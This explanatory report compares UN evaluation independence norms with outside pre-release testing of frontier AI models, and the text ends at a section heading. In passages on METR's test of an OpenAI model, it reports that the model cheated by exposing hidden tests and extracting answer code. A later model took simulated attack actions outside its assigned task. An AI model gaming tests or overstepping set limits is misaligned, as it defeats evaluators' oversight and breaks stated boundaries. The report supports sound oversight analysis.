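# UN Evaluator Independence Norms and Third-Party Testing of Frontier AI Models Before Release

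## What are UN evaluation and third-party AI testing?

In the United Nations system, an evaluation is a systematic study of what a piece of work achieved, where it fell short and why. UN agencies have their own evaluators and have agreed on norms that keep them separate from the staff who run the work. Third-party testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a much younger practice. A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Before releasing a new one, they often let an outside organisation test it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. In both practices, evaluators must judge an organisation that wants a good verdict and holds most of the evidence.

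### A country programme and its evaluators

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) plans its work in country programmes that run for about five years. Its 2022–2026 programme in Albania covered school buildings, social care, nature protection and legal aid, among other things. By the end of October 2025 it had raised $134 million, according to the UNDP Independent Evaluation Office's *Independent Country Programme Evaluation Albania* (2026). The European Union financed 63 percent of the country office's spending, largely because schools needed rebuilding after a 2019 earthquake. By agreement with the Albanian government, UNDP carried out most of the projects itself, so the country office is the implementer, the party that designs, manages or carries out whatever is being evaluated.

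The country office is under the Administrator, who heads UNDP. The Administrator and the rest of management answer to the Executive Board, a group of member states that governs UNDP and approves each country programme. The Independent Evaluation Office is part of UNDP and follows its staff rules. But under the evaluation policy of UNDP (2025), which runs to 2030, the office's director reports directly to the Board and has the final say on the content and release of its evaluations.

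For the Albania evaluation, the office assigned a lead evaluator and two research analysts, and hired two consultants. The team read project documents and audits, visited nine municipalities and held 226 interviews. Of these, 54 were with municipal and regional authorities, 45 with the national government, 32 with people the projects were meant to help and 20 with the country office itself. Internal and external reviewers checked the draft. The office then gave the country office, UNDP's regional bureau and the Albanian government a chance to comment, and published the evaluation in June 2026.

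The evaluators judged UNDP's work favourably overall, with some pointed reservations. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of people receiving social services in Albania rose from 11,000 to more than 39,000, and the evaluators credited UNDP with contributing to the increase. They could not determine how much of such progress was due to UNDP, because it was only one of the actors behind the reforms. They also concluded that UNDP's preference for running projects itself had slowed the transfer of work to Albanian institutions.

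Management had to answer the recommendations in writing, which UN agencies call a management response. One recommendation was to draw up a strategy for working with private companies. UNDP accepted it in full, named the team responsible and set a deadline of December 2026. Managers were designing the next Albanian programme at the time, and UNDP launched it that September (UNDP, 2026).

The evaluators still worked closely with the country office from day to day. They thank its leaders and its monitoring officer by name, and write that they could not have done the study without the office's support. They are independent in that the office cannot give them orders.

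### Central offices, decentralized evaluations and UNEG

The Independent Evaluation Office is a central evaluation office that studies each country programme infrequently. It has committed to doing so at least once every two cycles, and its previous study of Albania dates from 2015. In between, country offices commission evaluations, which UN agencies call decentralized. For example, UNDP Albania hired the consultancy Civitta for the final assessment of its project on planning for climate change, and the resulting *Albania National Adaptation Planning evaluation* names UNDP Albania as the client.

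In a decentralized evaluation, the implementer picks its own evaluator. UNDP's policy tries to limit the conflict of interest this creates. It requires evaluators to be independent outside consultants and bars UNDP staff with a stake in the result from doing the work. The central office also assesses the quality of the finished reports and gives the Board its findings. But a consultant who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient that the director of a central office does not have. According to the UNDP Independent Evaluation Office's *Evaluations* page, the public archive holds more than 7,000 evaluations since 1997.

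The norms behind both kinds of evaluation come from the UN Evaluation Group (UNEG), a professional network of the agencies' evaluation units. It had 54 member agencies and 7 observers in early 2025, according to WHO's *Enhancing evaluation in the UN* (2025). UNEG first wrote norms in 2005. The current text, *Norms and Standards for Evaluation* (2016), defines an evaluation as an assessment "conducted as systematically and impartially as possible" of anything from a single project to a whole institution's performance. The document names two purposes for evaluation, accountability and learning, and sets out fourteen norms, including independence and impartiality.

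UNEG has fairly little control over its members. They commit to putting the norms into practice "progressively", and the text states that an agency's size and resources affect what is possible. Peer reviews, in which evaluators from other agencies look at how a unit works, add some outside pressure.

### A test before release

In AI testing, the implementer is the developer, and what gets tested is a product about to go on sale. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released three GPT-5.6 models in the summer of 2026. Sol is the strongest, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. Customers get a model with safeguards around it, including software that monitors the model's answers as it writes them and can stop an unsafe one partway. OpenAI released the models with a system card, the developer's own report on the risks it looked for and the measures it took. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all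 three models as high-capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in the ability to improve AI systems.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tested Sol before the card came out on 9 July. METR (2026) published its findings on 26 June. The trade publication R&D World reported that OpenAI first gave the model to a group of trusted partners that same day.

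Such a test requires access to the model. OpenAI gave METR the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails. It also let METR read the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR then ran Sol on its standard set of software tasks. The model acts through a harness, a program that carries out its commands, returns the results and lets it try the next step. Without a harness, testers would see only what the model can do in conversation and would underestimate it. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Results depend heavily on it, including on how the instructions are worded. Testers also run each task several times, because the same model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

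METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. It did not get a figure it could trust, because Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with this harness. Cheating here means exploiting a flaw in the test or breaking the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to expose tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

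The estimate of Sol's time horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own test had failed, METR relied partly on evidence from the company it was testing. It tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

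Testers write up their results, but many readers will see only the developer's summary of them in its system card. Anthropic, for example, rates the risk from its model Claude Fable 5.1 in automated AI research as low, and adds that METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with that rating.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes two ways outsiders assess models besides running tasks. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to repeat those experiments, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to critique its methods and results instead. It adopted some of their recommendations and gave reasons for declining others. For GPT-5, it invited specialists to try their own biological scenarios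 on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much the model would help a novice.

### The testers

METR is the best documented of the outside testers. It studies AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and assesses whether developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations. Apollo Research is known for work on scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Other groups have a narrower focus. Irregular has assessed models' hacking ability, and SecureBio has a test of practical virology knowledge.

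Several governments have institutes that test AI models, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its results appear in developers' system cards. Anthropic, for example, reported the institute's trials of Claude Opus 5 on a cyber range, a mock network for practising attacks. According to the summary in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, the institute found that a later OpenAI model sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even after testers had clearly stated the limits.

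Being part of a government does not seem to put a tester in a much stronger position. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes one case. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testing campaigns confirmed the fix. The British institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Transformer writes that companies generally "allow" government institutes to test models before release.

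Third-party testing has changed quickly since March 2023, when it amounted to informal pilots and METR published its first report, on GPT-4 and an early Claude. METR now lists fifteen model evaluation reports, twelve of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, involved no company. Over 2025, METR shifted its focus from what a model can do to the wider question of how much risk it poses. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) traces this shift to its work on GPT-5 that summer. Two risk assessment exercises followed in 2026, and in October and November of that year Anthropic and OpenAI announced arrangements for embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

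### What kind of comparison this is

UNEG's norms govern evaluation in UN bodies and do not bind AI companies. The foreword invites evaluators around the world to adopt the norms and apply them where they fit, but this is voluntary. Comparing AI testing with the norms can show what a tester lacks, but a shortfall does not mean that a developer has broken a rule.

People who write about AI oversight already draw on other fields. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, compared AI with company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, and judged that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than any of them. Several of the paper's contributors work at METR or Apollo Research, which have an interest in more outside scrutiny of AI. The UN offers a different precedent, because a central evaluation office is part of the organisation it evaluates and relies more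 on rules than on separation to stay independent.

UNDP's evaluators work for the agency they evaluate, but their office has a standing claim to its records and can publish without management's consent. METR, an AI tester, has its own staff and donors, but AI testers have only the access and publication rights that their agreements with developers provide. Brundage and colleagues describe those agreements as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information. A UN evaluator with a separate employer but no right to the files would be in a weak position. The comparison therefore depends on what protects an evaluator from the organisation under evaluation, and whether that protection exists in AI testing.

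## What do the UN norms require of an evaluator?

UNEG's members adopted their current norms unanimously in April 2016. Ten of the fourteen norms are general and govern how anyone carries out an evaluation in the UN system. The other four are institutional and apply to the agency, which has to set up and pay for the office that will judge its work. Accompanying standards give the details. Much of the text covers other matters, such as human rights or helping countries evaluate their own programmes. The rules that protect an evaluator from the agency are mostly in Norm 4 (independence), Norm 5 (impartiality), Norms 11 to 13 (the agency's duties) and Standard 4.8 (choosing the team). These numbers follow the 2016 text, to which UNEG approved the addition of a norm and a standard on environmental and social impacts in 2025.

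### Independence and impartiality

Norm 4 divides independence into two kinds. One is organizational independence, which requires the central evaluation office to sit outside management, set its own agenda and have enough money to do its work. Its managers must be free to send reports directly to the people who will make decisions based on them, and they answer to the governing body, the agency's executive head or both. The head of evaluation can commission evaluations and publish them after quality checks, without undue influence from anyone.

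Behavioural independence applies to individual evaluators, who must be free to work impartially and report their conclusions without risking their careers. An office can have organisational independence without it, since a unit that reports to a governing body may still employ people who hope to get their next job from the managers they are criticising. A stubborn evaluator in the planning department can still write an honest report, but it would be unwise to design a system that relies on this.

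UNEG does not define "undue" influence, and the same text allows plenty of legitimate influence. Evaluators should consult the programme's stakeholders about the evaluation's design and test preliminary findings with them. It is also good practice to ask managers whether they could carry out a recommendation before making it. The evaluator has to judge when consultation becomes pressure while working with the people who may be applying it.

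Norm 4 has one sentence on access to information, which says that the independence of the office "underpins the free access to information that evaluators should have". This is a weak basis for demanding a file, because the sentence mentions no particular records, sets no deadline and does not require anyone to hand anything over. UNEG's earlier *Norms for Evaluation in the UN System* (2005) treated independence as a possible threat to access, saying that it "should not impinge the access" that evaluators have. By 2016 UNEG treated independence as a reason for access. In return, evaluators must protect sensitive data and people who speak in confidence, and discreetly report any wrongdoing they come across to auditors or investigators.

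Norm 5 requires impartiality, which UNEG breaks down into objectivity, professional integrity and absence of bias. It applies from the planning of an evaluation to the wording of its recommendations. Most of this is hard for an outsider to check, but the rule on conflicting roles is fairly easy. Team members must not have been directly responsible for setting policy for, designing or managing the subject of the evaluation, or expect to be in the near future. This also excludes someone who hasn't yet worked on a programme but is about to take it over, and so has a stake in the findings.

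The rule covers only direct responsibility, so a person who once gave the programme advice, or who works in a neighbouring unit, could still join the team. In 2005 UNEG put the same rule under independence and followed it with a broader one, that evaluators "must have no vested interest". The 2016 norms on independence and impartiality do not contain that phrase, and a general standard on ethics now deals with conflicts of interest. The 2016 rule is stricter about managers, because it drops "overall" from the 2005 phrase "overall management" and so also covers people who manage parts of a programme.

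UNDP has kept the idea of a vested interest, at least for the evaluations that its own managers commission. Under its definition, staff have such an interest if they are responsible for the subject of the evaluation or benefit from association with it. This goes further than Norm 5, because a person can benefit from a programme without having run it.

### Earlier versions of the rule

The separation of evaluators from managers is older than UNEG's norms. In 1991 the main donor governments adopted evaluation principles through the Development Assistance Committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD's *Evaluating Development Co-operation* summarises the principles and explains that a conflict of interest could arise if policymakers and managers were "solely responsible for evaluating their own activities". Independence reduces that risk and gives the evaluation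 legitimacy, while impartiality helps keep bias out of the findings.

The donors' preferred remedy was to take evaluation away from line management, meaning the managers who plan and run the aid. A central unit could do the work and report to the minister, the head of the aid agency or a board. Norm 4, which came 25 years later, leaves open a similar choice between the governing body and the executive head. The donors also accepted that some evaluation staff would stay attached to line management, as long as they reported to a central unit or to someone senior enough. They wanted every agency to make it easy to feed findings back into its plans, since a separate unit can lose touch with the people who should be reading its work. A later OECD study, *Policy and institutional arrangements*, calls the committee members' commitment to these principles steadfast.

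In December 2004, the UN General Assembly encouraged UNEG to harmonise how agencies evaluate. UNEG's first norms followed in 2005 and listed the OECD principles among their sources. They already separated evaluation from other management functions and let the evaluation office submit its reports directly. They also gave the head of evaluation the independence to supervise evaluations, report on them and track what management did afterwards.

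Unlike the 2016 text, UNEG's 2005 norms did not give the evaluation office responsibility for setting its own agenda or the head of evaluation sole charge of publication. Governing bodies, heads of agencies and heads of evaluation shared the duty to make findings public. A head of evaluation who needs an executive's cooperation to publish can end up negotiating over the contents.

### What the agency has to provide

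UNEG addresses the institutional norms to the agency because an evaluator cannot grant herself a budget or a secure job. Under Norm 11, the agency's leaders commit to using, publicising and following up evaluations, and they provide adequate and predictable resources. Predictability matters because even a well-funded office is vulnerable if managers can cut its budget after a harsh report.

Norm 12 calls for a written evaluation policy approved by the governing body, the executive head or both. The policy must set out safeguards for independence, benchmarks for funding, rules for decentralized evaluations and a schedule of peer reviews or other outside assessments. UNEG also wants the policy to count consultants as evaluators. Otherwise, an agency could protect its permanent evaluation staff but not the consultants who do much of the interviewing and drafting.

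Norm 13 requires the governing body, the executive head or both to establish an independent and competent evaluation office, appoint a qualified person to run it and make sure that evaluators can work without risk to their careers. The head of evaluation manages the office's money and staff. If an agency also has decentralized evaluations, the central office provides guidance and quality checks for them.

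Under Standard 4.8, whoever commissions an evaluation must select the team through an open and competitive process, and the core of the team must be experienced evaluators. UNEG advises against hiring outside evaluators who hold a strong professional opinion on the subject. If the work needs such a person, the team should use them as an adviser and check their views against other evidence. This rule is hard to follow in a field where few people know the subject and most of them have taken sides. The team should also include people from different regions and, where possible, from the country concerned, because they understand the setting and local people are more likely to accept their conclusions. UNEG also lists conflicts of interest as something to consider when recruiting evaluators.

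### How UNDP protects its evaluation director

UNDP applies these norms in its policy for 2025–2030, which calls organizational independence "structural" and defines it to include procedural and budgetary safeguards. Most of the safeguards concern one person, the director of the Independent Evaluation Office, who reports to the Executive Board and has the final say on what the office publishes.

The director serves a single seven-year term and cannot return to UNDP afterwards. UNDP (2025) says the term was previously five years. A director who could be reappointed, or who hoped to run a regional bureau next, would have a reason to stay on good terms with management towards the end of the term. The new rule removes both incentives, but a director could still hope for a post at another UN agency, where a reputation for being difficult might also count against them.

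UNDP can dismiss the director for poor performance, misconduct or malfeasance, but only after consulting the Board through its Bureau, the small group of members who organise its work. It cannot dismiss the director for public statements made in the course of the work if they comply with staff rules and the UN's standards of conduct. The director may deal directly with people outside UNDP. These rules go further than UNEG, which asks only for a general assurance that evaluators can speak freely without harm to their careers.

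The director also makes the final decision on hiring the office's staff. To set the agenda, the director consults management and then presents a multi-year plan and a costed programme of work that can be adjusted every year. The Board approves the programme and, every two years, the office's budget. When the office notices a problem that matters to the whole organisation, the director alerts senior managers but takes no part in deciding what to do. An evaluator who helped choose the solution would share responsibility for it and could hardly evaluate it later.

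The policy fills the gap that Norm 4 leaves on access by requiring the Administrator to ensure that the office has "unfettered access" to the data and information it needs to evaluate UNDP's performance. This is awkward because the Administrator heads the organisation under evaluation. But the Administrator, unlike the director, can order a slow country office to produce a document. If the Administrator obstructed access, the director could still complain to the Board.

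### How much money is enough?

UNEG lets each agency set the size of its evaluation budget, with a benchmark of 0.5 to 3 percent of the agency's expenditure. The benchmark comes from the Joint Inspection Unit, whose inspectors examine the management of UN organisations. The unit's *Analysis of the evaluation function in the United Nations system* (Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas, 2014) covered 28 organisations, 24 of which had a central evaluation function.

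The inspectors, Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas, wrote that the "general view" found the range worth considering, depending on an agency's size, its mandate and the kinds of evaluation it does. This is less definite than UNEG's account, which says they concluded that organisations should consider the range. They did not derive it from the cost of doing evaluations well. Agencies kept their budgets in such different ways that nobody could compare them properly, and the few that had set their own target had no apparent financial basis for it. The inspectors explain that the range is so wide because some costs of running an evaluation office are the same whatever the agency's size, so a small agency has to spend a larger share.

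Actual spending was much lower. Central evaluation offices operated on about 0.3 percent of their organisations' expenditure on average, and most received between 0.05 and 0.39 percent. The inspectors judged this inadequate. They also found that better-funded offices tended to be better developed. This is weaker evidence for increasing funding than it may seem, because an agency that takes evaluation seriously will probably both fund its office and run it well.

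UNDP aims to spend 1 percent of its programme resources on evaluation each year and reserves 0.3 percent for the central office. Of the $134 million UNDP had raised in Albania, 1 percent is $1.34 million and 0.3 percent is about $400,000, although the target applies to the whole organisation and not to each country. The inspectors were discussing central offices, so the 0.3 percent is the figure to compare with theirs, although they used total expenditure as the base. It is below their range and about the same as the average they thought too low.

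The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) describes its new policy as setting clearer commitments on resources, with up to 1 percent of the programme budget for evaluations. A decade earlier, the inspectors had recorded a WHO norm of 3 to 5 percent for central and decentralized evaluation together. The two figures may not cover the same activities, but if they do, the target has fallen a long way. Neither agency promises a minimum, since UNDP "will aim" to reach its figure and WHO's "up to 1 percent" is a ceiling.

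The source of an evaluation office's funding also matters. UN agencies receive core contributions, which they can allocate themselves, and non-core contributions, which donors give for particular purposes. In the 13 organisations with good enough data, non-core money paid for 24 percent of evaluation. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas acknowledged that this money had helped offices get their work done. But it was unpredictable, and it affected which subjects the offices covered and how independent they were. Offices that relied more on core funding were more independent, though the inspectors warned that they had too little data for a firm conclusion.

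### What management still controls

The same documents leave management with a good deal of influence. At UNDP, the Administrator appoints the evaluation director. The Administrator has to consult the Board, which receives a written account of the selection criteria and process, but the policy does not require the Board's consent. An advisory committee on audit and evaluation also gives the Administrator its opinion. The person who runs the organisation therefore chooses who will judge it. The single term and the limits on dismissal make it hard to use the appointment as leverage later, but they cannot prevent the Administrator from choosing someone mild.

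As part of UNDP, the Independent Evaluation Office also uses the same support services as every other division, including personnel, finance and computing. The office decides which country programmes to evaluate first, but the regional bureaux that supervise those programmes have some influence because the office consults them closely. UNEG allows management more influence than Norm 4 suggests. Under Standard 1.3, the governing body "and/or management" should be able to review and endorse the evaluation plan.

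That "and/or" appears throughout the norms and is probably their biggest weakness. An agency could have its executive head approve the evaluation policy, appoint the head of evaluation and receive the reports, all without the governing body, and still comply with Norms 4, 12 and 13. UNDP gives its Board a larger role by choice. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas looked at where independence was still lacking across the UN and pointed mainly to the position of the head of evaluation and to reporting lines.

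The commitment to the norms is only "progressive", so an agency that falls short can say it is still working towards them. Copying the norms into a policy is also easier than applying them. The inspectors found that many agencies had adopted the 2005 norms mechanically, and that only 46 percent of agencies with a central evaluation office had a policy that adapted the norms in detail to their own circumstances.

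Decentralized evaluations, which UNDP's country offices, regional bureaux and headquarters units commission, have the weakest protection because the organizational half of Norm 4 applies only to the central office. Their remaining safeguards are behavioural independence, the rule against prior involvement and the central office's quality check. UNDP tells its managers to take all necessary actions to ensure that the process and the people they hire are objective and impartial, so it relies on implementers to guard against their own influence.

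UNEG's standards can even add to that influence. An evaluator who wants to change the terms of reference, which set the questions and method, needs approval from whoever commissioned the evaluation. In a decentralized evaluation, that is the unit that runs the programme. An evaluation may also have a steering group of stakeholders, who guide the work as well as advise on it. A consultant in this position has no seven-year term and no board to appeal to. Decentralized evaluations are a large part of the system. If UNDP meets its 1 percent funding target, 0.7 percent is left for the rest of the evaluation function after the central office's share.

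### Nine separate requirements

An evaluator can have strong protection in one respect and none in another. A director with a secure job may be short of money, and a well-funded team may be unable to publish. The norms contain nine requirements that an arrangement can meet or fail one at a time:

1. Reporting line (Norm 4): the head of evaluation answers to the governing body or the executive head, and not to the managers of the work under evaluation.
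2. Agenda (Norm 4): the evaluation office decides what to evaluate, even if others comment on the plan or endorse it.
3. Budget (Norms 4, 11 and 13): the agency provides enough money, predictably, and the head of evaluation manages it.
4. Access (Norm 4): evaluators can freely obtain information about the thing they are evaluating.
5. Staffing (Norm 13 and Standard 4.8): the head of evaluation manages the office's staff, and evaluation teams come from an open competition.
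6. Career protection (Norms 4 and 13): evaluators do not put their future work at risk by reaching an unwelcome conclusion.
7. No prior involvement (Norm 5): nobody on the team has been directly responsible for the subject's policy, design or management, or expects to be soon.
8. Publication (Norm 4): the head of evaluation can release a quality-checked report without undue influence from anyone.
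9. Management response (Norm 14): the people to whom the recommendations are addressed reply to them formally, and the agency follows up on what they agreed to do.

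## Why separate evaluators from implementers, and does it work?

UN agencies keep their evaluators separate because they expect people who run a programme, or who depend on those who run it, to judge it too kindly. Robert Picciotto developed much of the theory behind this. He headed the World Bank's evaluation office from 1992 to 2002 and reported to the Bank's Board, so he is defending an arrangement he worked under. *Evaluation Independence in Organizations* (Picciotto, 2013) draws on organizational theory, the economics of institutions and his experience at the Bank.

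Picciotto argues in *The Logic of Evaluation Independence and Its Relevance to International Financial Institutions* that people tolerate authority only if they see those in charge as responsible. When a project fails, someone therefore has to find out whether its managers made a mistake or were unlucky. The managers know the most about what happened, but they also have the most to lose if they are found at fault.

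### How evaluations become too kind

People find it hard to judge their own work. Picciotto quotes the evaluation theorist Michael Scriven, who wrote that the person monitoring a programme is "usually the godfather of the program, sometimes its inventor". Such a person can be wrong without being dishonest. *Reflections on Independence in Evaluation* (Boehmer, Fernandez Ordonez and Sharma, 2021) describes how an evaluator can dwell on the one part of a project that confirms what they already believed. Outsiders do this too, but they are less likely to start out believing the project is good.

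An evaluator on the organisation's staff may also fear for their career, even if nobody threatens them, because they can see who will decide on their next post. The World Bank dealt with this in 1975 by making its head of evaluation report directly to the Board and barring the head from later jobs at the Bank, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group. But Michaelowa and Borrmann (2005), in *What Determines Evaluation Outcomes?*, point out that the ban covered only the head. The other evaluators still had some reason to keep the rest of the Bank happy.

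Outside consultants have no career in the organisation to protect, but they need their next contract. Picciotto regards dependence on fees from the managers they evaluate as a major threat to an evaluation's integrity, and in a blog post even calls the term "independent consultant" an oxymoron. This is a little strong, since a consultant with many clients can afford to lose one.

Managers also control much of what an evaluator sees, so they can bias a report even if every sentence in it is true. A project manager can choose the documents, arrange the interviews and join field trips. Michaelowa and Borrmann note that an evaluator short of time and money will value this help highly, and may accept a flattering selection in return for an easier job. Picciotto adds that an organisation can delay an evaluation until after the decision it might have affected, or steer it towards unimportant parts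 of the programme.

Readers can rarely detect any of this. The taxpayers who fund aid do not receive it, and the people who receive it cannot vote in the donor country. Michaelowa and Borrmann, following the economist Bertin Martens, call this a broken feedback loop. A reader who cannot repeat an evaluation has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Picciotto therefore borrows a distinction from accountants, who require independence in appearance as well as independence of mind. If an honest evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest, readers may have no good reason to believe even an accurate report. Boehmer and colleagues suggest publishing the data so that others can analyse it. This would help, but many evaluations rely on interviews that have to stay confidential.

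### A model of the evaluator's choice

Michaelowa and Borrmann turned these incentives into a model. The evaluator chooses λ, the amount by which the report overstates the project's success, to maximise

U(λ) = (1 − θ)A(λ) + θQ(λ) + Z(λ)

Here A is the commissioning agency's approval, which may lead to more contracts. Q is the report's quality, which supports the evaluator's reputation elsewhere and falls as the bias grows. Z is how pleasant the fieldwork is, which rises with the bias because a friendly evaluator gets more help from the project manager. The weight θ ranges from 0, for someone who depends entirely on this agency, to 1, for someone with plenty of other work.

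The agency's approval has a formula of its own:

A(λ) = γ[Y(λ) + λ − g(λ)]

Y is the project's true result, g is the expected harm to the agency from being found out, and γ is how much the project matters to the agency. A flattering report helps the agency defend its budget. But as the exaggeration grows, g rises at an increasing rate. Y also falls, because managers who expect lenient evaluations make less effort. Under these assumptions, the agency wants a limited amount of bias.

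An evaluator who ignored the agency would still accept a little bias in return for easier fieldwork. If the agency wants more bias than that, the evaluator settles on a level between the two. Bias is lower when the evaluator has other clients, or when the unit commissioning the evaluation handles hundreds of projects, since no single result matters much to it. Evaluating a project years after it ended also reduces bias, because the manager has moved on. Bias is worst when the project manager picks the evaluator, and it can then exceed even what the agency would like.

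The model also implies that an internal evaluator can be more independent than a consultant. θ can reach 1 for the head of an evaluation office who has a fixed term and no prospect of further work in the organisation, but it is close to 0 for a consultant who works for only one agency.

Michaelowa and Borrmann chose the shapes of these curves and left out honesty as a motive in its own right. Their model is useful for working out how the pressures combine, but it cannot measure how strong they are.

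### How often do evaluators come under pressure?

*You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, 37 percent of whom replied. Among respondents, 42 percent said an important stakeholder had pressured them to misrepresent findings, and 70 percent of that group said it had happened more than once. The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look better than the evaluator thought they were.

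Evaluators who had been pressured may have been more likely to respond to the survey. But even if none of the non-respondents had been pressured, at least 15 percent of the whole sample had.

In nearly 40 percent of the episodes, respondents believed the stakeholder knew they were asking for misrepresentation. Many of the other stakeholders may have sincerely thought the evaluator was wrong. Respondents said the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16 percent of episodes, and Morris and Clark concluded that evaluators handle most of these situations reasonably well. The true rate of misrepresentation may be higher, since people don't like to admit that they gave in.

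Researchers at the London School of Economics surveyed 205 people who had worked on studies for the British government between 2005 and 2011. They found "sufficient evidence" to suggest that governments put pressure on academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Government-commissioned researchers 'leaned on'* (2013). One respondent described having "to fight continually to maintain the integrity of the research design", so the pressure can begin before there are any findings to change. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) describes survey results from several countries as worrying.

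These surveys make it hard to dismiss the theory as cynical. But they combine responses from people who work under many different arrangements, so the totals cannot show whether a separate evaluation office reduces the pressure.

### Does it matter who picks the evaluator?

Michaelowa and Borrmann tested their model on German aid. GTZ, the government's agency for technical cooperation, reviewed its projects while they were still running. In 2000 it began letting project managers choose their own reviewers. Managers tended to pick a colleague who ran another project and might later pick them in return. The share of projects rated successful rose from 87 percent in 1998–99 to 97 percent in 2000.

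Although the projects could have improved, GTZ's managers rated only 82 percent of their own finished projects successful in 2000, down from 88 percent in 1998–99. The reviewers the managers had chosen gave more generous ratings than the managers themselves. Michaelowa and Borrmann's explanation is that a bad review midway could end a project, and the manager's job with it, while a manager whose project was over had less to lose.

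One year of data is weak evidence, though. The success rate in GTZ's reviews had risen even more, from 74 percent in 1994 to 88 percent in 1995, before managers chose the reviewers.

The German development ministry, which oversees GTZ and the development bank KfW, had some of their projects evaluated as well, mostly by outside consultants. Michaelowa and Borrmann compared its ratings with those from the two agencies' own evaluations:

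| Projects | Who commissioned the evaluation | Years | Rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTZ | GTZ | 1994–2000 | 87% |
| GTZ | Ministry | 1990–1996 | 67% |
| KfW | KfW | 1988–2001 | 74% |
| KfW | Ministry | 1990–1996 | 71% |

The ministry's evaluators found the two agencies about equally successful, so GTZ's high ratings probably do not reflect better projects. KfW evaluated its projects after they had ended, typically with staff from other departments, and its ratings were close to the ministry's. However, the ministry and the agencies used different scales, their ratings cover different years, and they may not have rated the same projects. Most of GTZ's figure also predates the rule that let managers choose, so that rule cannot explain most of the 20-point gap.

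The World Bank provides a better comparison, because its managers and evaluators rated the same projects. Managers wrote a completion report for every project. The evaluation office did a desk review of each report and studied about a quarter of the projects in depth, often years later. Picciotto ran the office for most of the period from 1994 to 2002. Each year in that period, managers rated 71 to 87 percent of the projects studied in depth as successful, while evaluators rated 62 to 86 percent as successful. The managers' figure was about six percentage points higher on average, although it was three points lower in 2000. Depending on the year, evaluators rated 16 to 41 percent of the projects lower than managers had.

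The managers may have been more optimistic than this comparison suggests, because it uses their ratings after the desk check. On the other hand, an evaluator who arrives years later can see whether the benefits lasted, which the manager could not have known. A small gap is also ambiguous. Michaelowa and Borrmann point out that the ratings would converge either if the threat of a review made managers honest or if managers had won the evaluators over. They favour the first explanation for the World Bank.

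They also examined 882 World Bank projects evaluated between 1993 and 2003. Among projects with the same marks for Bank and borrower performance, overall ratings became slightly harsher over time. They suggest that the evaluation office had grown stricter as it became more independent. The trend was barely statistically significant, and other World Bank publications had interpreted falling success rates as a sign that the Bank's work was becoming less effective.

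### Evidence from UN reports

*Institutional design and biases in evaluation reports by international organizations* (Eckhard, Jankauskas and Leuschner, 2023) is a larger comparison, covering 1,082 evaluation reports from nine UN bodies, including UNDP, UNICEF and WHO. A language model sorted nearly a million sentences into positive judgements, negative judgements and neutral description, with 89 percent accuracy. The researchers then calculated what share of each report's judgements was positive.

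In the executive summaries of decentralized evaluations, 55 percent of judgements were positive, compared with 46 percent in those from central offices. The gap remained when Eckhard and colleagues compared reports from the same organisation and allowed for differences between years. In a summary with about 60 judgements, it amounts to five or six more positive ones. The gap in the main text was about five points, so the difference is larger in the part that board members are most likely to read.

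Some of the gap may arise because decentralized evaluations often cover single projects, which are easier to complete successfully than an organisation-wide strategy. In a separate calculation that adjusted for this and for differences between the organisations, the gap in the summaries fell to about five points. Central offices may also choose to evaluate programmes they already suspect are in trouble. None of these comparisons assigned evaluators at random, unlike an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

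Eckhard and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who controlled the central office's budget, agenda and choice of director. They found no significant difference between organisations where member states controlled these and those where management did. This counts against the view that the reporting line is the main safeguard, but there were only three organisations in each group, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

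The result on who commissions the evaluation is probably the more important one for AI testing, because a developer that arranges tests of its own model is in much the same position as a country office that hires a consultant to evaluate its project.

Commercial interests can also distort evaluations. Eckhard and colleagues cite work by Malik and Stone, who found inflated evaluations of World Bank projects that involved multinational companies. Malik and Stone blamed corporate lobbying and collusion by Bank staff.

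### How well do UN agencies follow their own norms?

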